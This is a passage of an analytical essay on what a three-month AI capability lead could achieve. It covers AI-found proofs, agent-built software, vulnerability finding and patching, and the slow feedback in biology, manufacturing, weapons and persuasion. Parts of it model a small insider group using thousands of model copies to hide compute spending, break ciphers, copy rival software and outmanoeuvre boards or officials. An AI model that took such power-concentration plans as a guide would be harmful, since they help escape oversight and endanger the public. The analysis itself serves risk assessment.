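The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) settled a question about quantum computers in less time than OpenAI needed for Navier–Stokes. In the late 2000s, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof. PSI then moved the system on to related problems, and while working on them it improved the original result twice. Converting the three days into labor-years would require knowing how many agents ran. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson says he doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed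 beyond the model itself.

An internal Claude model has also found a major result about 3-SAT, a standard logic problem that asks whether any combination of true and false settings satisfies a list of conditions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents the model's algorithm, the core of which it found without human intervention. The result refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI announced its own refutation at almost the same time, so neither company had much of a lead on this problem, regardless of how much labor it had available.

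### Software with a good set of tests

Software tests let a computer check code, roughly as Lean checks mathematical proofs. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

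Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could pick a different test. Compiling the Linux kernel, however, was one giant task. The agents all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

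Carlini solved this by changing the test. He compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in the files the new compiler had compiled. This let 16 agents look for different bugs in different files at once, where previously there had been work for only one. The result suggests that the parallelization penalty depends partly on how cleverly someone divides the checking.

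If the 16 agents ran the whole time, they put in about 5,400 hours, or 2.7 labor-years. In a review for Modular, Chris Lattner, who built the compiler Clang, compared the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, before years of refinement. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those compiled by GCC with all optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the limitations, but new features kept breaking existing features. Further labor-years from the same model would probably have added little.

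| Run | Agents | Running time | Labor-years at one expert hour per agent-hour | Output tokens per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 440 | 148,000 |
| Euler | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | 2.5 | not known |
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 2.7 | 26,000 |
| Riemann hypothesis, second attempt | about 60 | a day and a half | 1.1 | 14,000 at most |

The last column suggests that agent-hours should not be treated as a standard unit. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote more than five times as much per hour as the compiler agents, perhaps because the compiler agents spent much of their time running tests. Carlini noticed that Claude would spend hours on tests if left alone, so he added an option to run only a small random sample of them.

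Ryan Greenblatt got similar results with agents in early 2026. His Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), reports on two projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. Greenblatt had spent one or two hours writing instructions, so each hour of his time produced about 250 to 2,000 hours of work, not counting the time he spent on occasional reminders. He expects 15 minutes of advice a day would have helped a lot, because the agents made mistakes that were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project.

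Greenblatt attributes the long runs to error recovery. An agent that writes its own tests can notice a bad decision and fix it, so a single mistake rarely ruins the project. This lets the agent keep making progress far longer than its judgment alone would allow.

Greenblatt also gave the agents a third task, which was to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimized well. It was just as easy to check, but the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. They had few good ideas, chose poorly among them and lost time waiting for runs to finish. METR's agents got stuck in much the same way on the NanoGPT speedrun.

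### What the announcements leave out

Companies say more about the problems their models solve than about the ones they don't. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had each seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumor that OpenAI had made around 500 attempts. If that is right, and the failures cost as much as the successes, each solution cost up to about $100,000 with the failures included.

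OpenAI has since published statistics on attempted problems along with its October results. Epoch AI fixed a list of 68 unsolved problems in advance, with Lean to check the answers. Anyone who tests a model on the whole list can count its failures as well as its successes.

The Navier–Stokes run has a similar gap. OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems it tried that week, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. If we scale labor-years in proportion to tokens, the whole effort took about 1,000 labor-years. Some of the remaining tokens went to the Euler result, but many went to Millennium problems that the agents didn't solve.

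The cost figures are also rough. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. At $150 an hour, 440 labor-years of expert work would cost $132 million, about 20 times as much. The model OpenAI used was more capable than Astra and may have cost more to run.

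A checked proof is not always useful, either. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Its advantage begins only with vastly larger inputs. The result changed what theorists believe about hard problems, but it won't make any program run faster.

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz compared one proof to the writing of someone on psychedelics. A company can use a correct result without understanding it, but people who want to direct the next stage of research will have to wait until someone understands it.

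### Which of an insider's tasks can be checked

In three months, a small group with 2,000 copies of a model, as in the earlier example, could put in about five times as many agent-hours as the Navier–Stokes run. If its agents used tokens at the same rate, the tokens would cost about $32 million at Astra's public prices. The group would have trouble hiding a bill that large from anyone who tracked spending on computing, though a project the size of Carlini's would be much easier to hide.

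Breaking a cipher closely resembles the mathematical runs, because an insider could encrypt a test message and see at once whether an attack recovers it. Anthropic reports that Claude can find mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms, as well as errors in the programs that use them. Looking for flaws in a copy of a program is similar. A computer can also check a copy of a rival's software against the original, and Greenblatt found agents especially good at making such copies.

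Agents can check only some AI research for themselves. Redwood Research's examples include optimizing code for an exactly specified experiment, building simple internal tools and running small tests that are cheap to score. Most research at AI companies needs expensive tests or good judgment. An insider who wanted a better model would therefore get plenty of finished code from the copies, but would still have to wait for large experiments.

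Legal analysis and political planning need few extra chips but are much harder to check. Agents could confirm in seconds that every case in a legal brief exists and that every quotation is accurate. But if 2,000 copies each wrote a different brief, no computer could determine which one a judge would accept, so the group would have to choose from the few it had time to read. It would have the same problem with 2,000 plans for winning over a board of directors, and it could try only one or two of them before the board knew what it was doing.

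## Work that has to wait for the outside world

A computer can check a proof in seconds, but nobody can learn that quickly whether a drug is safe or whether voters will accept a new tax. AI copies working on such problems have to wait for cells to grow, parts to arrive or people to make up their minds. In this kind of work, the value of a three-month lead depends on how many rounds of trial and correction fit into three months, and on whether better thinking can reduce the number needed.

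### Amodei's estimate for biology

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed these limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million copies at ten times human speed would do 2.5 million raw labor-years of work in three months.

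Amodei lists five things that would hold AI systems back. Processes in the outside world take time, and experiments often have to build on one another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where accelerator results are too few to choose between the many theories. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far more intelligent forecaster could see only slightly further ahead. Laws and habits slow work down, as the rules on clinical trials do. Physics also sets absolute limits, such as the minimum energy a computation needs.

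He still expects major discoveries in biology to come at least ten times as often with AI, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

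Amodei is very skeptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Both would be at least 100 times the normal pace. The longer period leaves time for unavoidable rounds of experiments, after which many projects could finish in parallel. At a steady ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead would produce two and a half years of biological progress. But if Amodei is right about the unavoidable delay, much of that progress would arrive after the lead had ended.

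Amodei has since made a bolder forecast. In a November 2026 video for investors in Anthropic's share sale, he said that in less than ten years AI could stop four diseases from being major unsolved problems, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). His forecast in the 2024 essay counted the years only from when AI of the imagined ability existed.

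Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review called such a timetable impossible because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing. That is slightly overstated, since a drug that entered trials within three years could still finish in time. But most drugs that enter trials fail, and there would be no time for a second attempt.

### Cells, animals and patients

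The times below for cells and animals come from Amodei, and those for trials are the usual ranges given by the US Food and Drug Administration.

| Step | Usual time | Rounds that fit into three months |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment on cells | days to weeks | about 13, at a week each |
| Experiment on animals | months | one at most |
| Phase 1 trial (safety in a small group) | several months | none |
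| Phase 2 trial (dose and first signs of benefit) | several months to 2 years | none |
| Phase 3 trial (large comparison) | 1 to 4 years | none |

Clinical trials can go faster. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Moderna had designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic code, so even a thousandfold speed-up in design would have saved less than a week. Two months of testing would still take up most of a three-month lead.

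AI has so far sped up mostly the work around the trials. Anthropic's Claude cut the time for reviewing pharmaceutical documents by 89 percent, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*. If such reviews had delayed a seven-year program by six months in total, the same cut would save a little over five months and make the program 1.07 times as fast. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, told MIT Technology Review that AI was "creeping into everything we are doing every day" but would not solve drug development in a day.

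Pfizer wants to double the number of promising drugs that it can successfully test in late-stage studies. Doing so would double the number of useful drugs without shortening any trial, much as better research taste gets more out of the same experiments. This would help a company over a decade, but not during a lead that ended before the first trial finished.

AI can make finding a drug much faster. *Cossed Wires* (Boykey Sidley, 2026) cites a treatment for pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug. The first volunteers received it in 2021, and results from a mid-stage trial with 71 patients came out in 2025. By then the trials had taken more than twice as long as the discovery, and the largest trial was still to come.

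Automated laboratories reduce the time spent handling experiments and let researchers run more of them at once. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for Ginkgo's robots and cut the cost of making a protein without living cells by 40 percent. The robots ran the reactions in six rounds, about 6,000 at a time. Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported in 2025 that its automated chemistry lab could measure a reaction every half second while it ran, instead of waiting up to an hour for it to finish. This produced at least ten times as much data but did not speed up the reactions.

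For experiments on living cells, the gain in speed would be smaller. Suppose a weekly experiment takes two days of preparation and five days of cell growth. If robots cut the preparation to two hours, a three-month lead would allow 18 rounds instead of 13. The robots could also run hundreds of cultures in each round, which would help more if the AI had hundreds of good ideas to test.

### Factories, machines and weapons

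Large machines take years to develop even when nobody has to wait for cells or patients. The United States chose the design of the F-35 fighter jet in 2001. The first one flew in 2006, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. In 1940, North American Aviation built the prototype of the P-51 Mustang in about 100 days. The F-35 therefore took so long largely because of its complexity and the way governments buy aircraft. But even the Mustang did not fly in combat until 1942, because the company still had to test it, correct it and produce it in quantity.

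Building a factory can take longer than designing what it will make. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. Even in a finished factory, an advanced chip takes about three months to make. If a leader designed a better AI chip on the first day of a three-month lead and a factory could start making it at once, the first chips would arrive about when its rival caught up.

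Robots could shorten construction by working around the clock. A single weekday shift covers 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so robots that never stopped could in principle do two years of such work in under six months. Some steps would speed up less, such as curing concrete, which normally takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength. Trammell accepts that better robots might eventually rebuild a factory much faster, but the leader would first need those robots, which existing factories would have to build.

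Weapons also add delay because a realistic test can destroy the weapon. A missile developer has to build another missile for each flight and clear a test range for it. Simulation reduces the number of flights, but the developer still needs some real ones to find where the simulation is wrong. Developers can correct small drones much faster. In Ukraine, drone makers have changed their designs within weeks when the other side learned to jam them, so a three-month lead could be long enough for several versions. A leader could also write new software for existing weapons, which requires no factory, though an army would still want to test it before relying on it.

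### Finding software flaws and getting them fixed

In software security, finding a flaw takes mostly computing power, but getting it repaired takes other people's cooperation. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations its Claude Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, working with Mozilla earlier that year, Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity.

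Anthropic itself also searches open-source software and keeps a public count of the results (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier figures below come from a copy of that count posted by the security site Openwall (2026) and from the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| | Late May 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
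| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |

In just over five months, Anthropic found 28 possible flaws for every one that maintainers patched. The maintainers patched about 100 a month, and at that rate the 4,458 reported flaws still unpatched would take nearly four years to clear, even if no new reports came in.

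VulnCheck's count looks worse, with only 217 flaws fixed and another 4,866 that had reached maintainers but had no recorded fix, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the 629 include every released fix that Anthropic knows about. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

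VulnCheck found only 15 additional fixes in the ledger between September 8 and November 2. But Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 over about the same period, from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Fixing continued, but far more slowly than finding, as Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws in those two months.

Some of the flaws on the list are not real or not serious. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as minor. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude called 91.5 percent severe or critical, while maintainers called 51.3 percent severe or critical.

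People have to check which suspected flaws are real, and too few people are available to do it. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Companies that own their code can move faster. According to Anthropic, a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches.

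More AI labor could also write the patches, but the results so far are poor. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws. Few patches blocked every known way to attack while preserving the program's intended behavior. Newer models may do better, but maintainers would still want to check a patch before adding it to software that millions of people use.

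A released patch protects only the systems that install it. Organizations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days for other flaws, according to a Moody's report covered in Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026). The data end in February 2026, so patching may have sped up since.

Suppose a group that wants to break into systems and a group that wants to protect everyone each have the best model to themselves for 90 days, and both find a serious flaw on day 10. The attackers have up to 80 days to use it before their lead ends. The defenders report it, and the maintainers publish a patch on day 40. If the median time to install the patch is 107 days, half of the affected systems have it by day 147, almost two months after the lead ended. The defenders also have to close every flaw an attacker might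 use, because a single working flaw is enough for an attack.

But most flaws are of little use to attackers. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only 2 of the 442 published flaws it had traced to Anthropic. At the same rate, about 170 of all 37,966 findings would be useful to attackers. The true number could be higher, because nobody has a patch for a secret flaw, or lower, because many of the findings may not be real.

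Finding flaws faster has not yet led to a similar rise in attacks. In *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, Pogorelec (2026) writes that AI played an operational role in only 8 percent of the threat reports that the security firm Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets. But attackers who exploited a newly published serious flaw started an average of three days after its disclosure, long before most organizations would have patched it.

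Defenders also lose their advantage once attackers can find the same flaws with freely available models. Moody's cites a UK government estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity. If half of all systems take 107 days to install a patch, maintainers must release it within about two weeks of the leader finding the flaw for those systems to be protected before a four-month gap closes, or within about three and a half months for a seven-month gap. A head start in finding flaws therefore helps defenders who can get patches out in weeks much more than those who need half a year.

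### Persuasion and political strategy

Some feedback on persuasion arrives quickly. In a 2025 study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They compared people's political views before and after they talked with the models, and found that further training could make a model up to about 50 percent more persuasive. A developer that ran one such test a day could run about 90 during a three-month lead.

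The number of people available limits how much a campaign can learn from those tests. To detect a difference of one percentage point between two messages, a campaign typically needs about 39,000 people to see each one. AI could write 1,000 messages in minutes, but comparing them all with a control group at that precision would take about 39 million people. A campaign could test far fewer people if it looked only for large effects, but large effects are rare in politics.

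Campaigns could use simulated voters to weed out the worst messages before any real person saw them. In 2024, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence that AI can replace some surveys, but weaker evidence about elections, because voters hear from both sides for months and answering a survey differs from turning up to vote.

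Elections themselves give very little feedback. A three-month lead contains at most one national election, and usually none, so a campaign can't learn from a defeat and try again. It also can't rerun an election to see whether a different strategy would have done better. Opponents change their plans once they notice what a campaign is doing, which makes lessons from earlier tests less useful.

Strategy inside an institution allows more moves, but each move still has to wait for someone's answer. In the earlier example, a small group runs 2,000 copies of a model at a serial speed of 50. If the group makes an offer to a minister and gets a reply the next day, its copies can do about 270 raw labor-years of work while it waits. They could prepare a response to every likely answer and draft the legal documents for each. The group would enter every round far better prepared than its opponents,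 but the minister might still refuse or ask for a month to decide.

Procedures also add fixed waits. An American government agency that proposes a rule usually gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment, which could take up as much as two thirds of the lead. A group willing to break the rules could skip such waits, but it would still need officials, soldiers or staff to cooperate, and it might not find out whether they would until it gave the order.

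### How far thinking can replace trials

Better thinking can remove some of these waits. The scientists at Los Alamos understood their uranium design for the atomic bomb well enough that the United States used it on Hiroshima without first testing a complete bomb. But they didn't trust their calculations for the more complicated plutonium design, so they tested it in New Mexico in July 1945. The uranium design was wasteful but predictable, and a leader short of time might make the same trade by choosing a cruder design that needs less testing. Similarly, a drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial than a slightly better version of an existing one.

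The United States held its last nuclear explosive test in 1992, and its laboratories now check warheads with computer models and smaller experiments instead. But the models draw on data from more than 1,000 earlier tests and are most reliable for weapons similar to those already tested. A developer working on something new would have no such data.

The same is true of AI's best-known success in biology, DeepMind's AlphaFold. It can predict a protein's shape in minutes, where laboratory work could take months or years, but DeepMind trained it on more than 100,000 structures that researchers had determined over about half a century. The prediction also replaces only one step in making a drug. Google's drug company Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spinout, raised $5 billion in November 2026 but had not yet begun a human trial, according to Newsroom America.

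Amodei gives CRISPR, a gene-editing method, as evidence that many discoveries wait for an idea rather than an experiment. Biologists had known about the natural system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool. In the early 2000s, Francisco Mojica searched genetic databases and found that some of the DNA in the system matched viruses. AI could have done that search in an afternoon once the data existed. But researchers then had to infect bacteria with viruses to show that the system protected the bacteria, and they needed further laboratory work to learn which parts cut DNA. Faster thinking could have taken years off the development of CRISPR, but probably couldn't have shortened it to three months.

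Some waiting therefore comes from people failing to notice what their data already show, and a leader could remove that part almost at once. It could also use simulators that already work. A new simulator takes longer to become useful, because someone has to compare its predictions with real results. Nordqvist's *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (2026) describes a September 2026 review of AI in clinical trials. According to the review, AI could help researchers decide sooner whether a treatment deserves further testing, but the promised savings need validation before anyone trusts them. A leader could check such a tool against old trials within days, but for a new kind of drug with no comparable trials, it would have to wait for results from patients.
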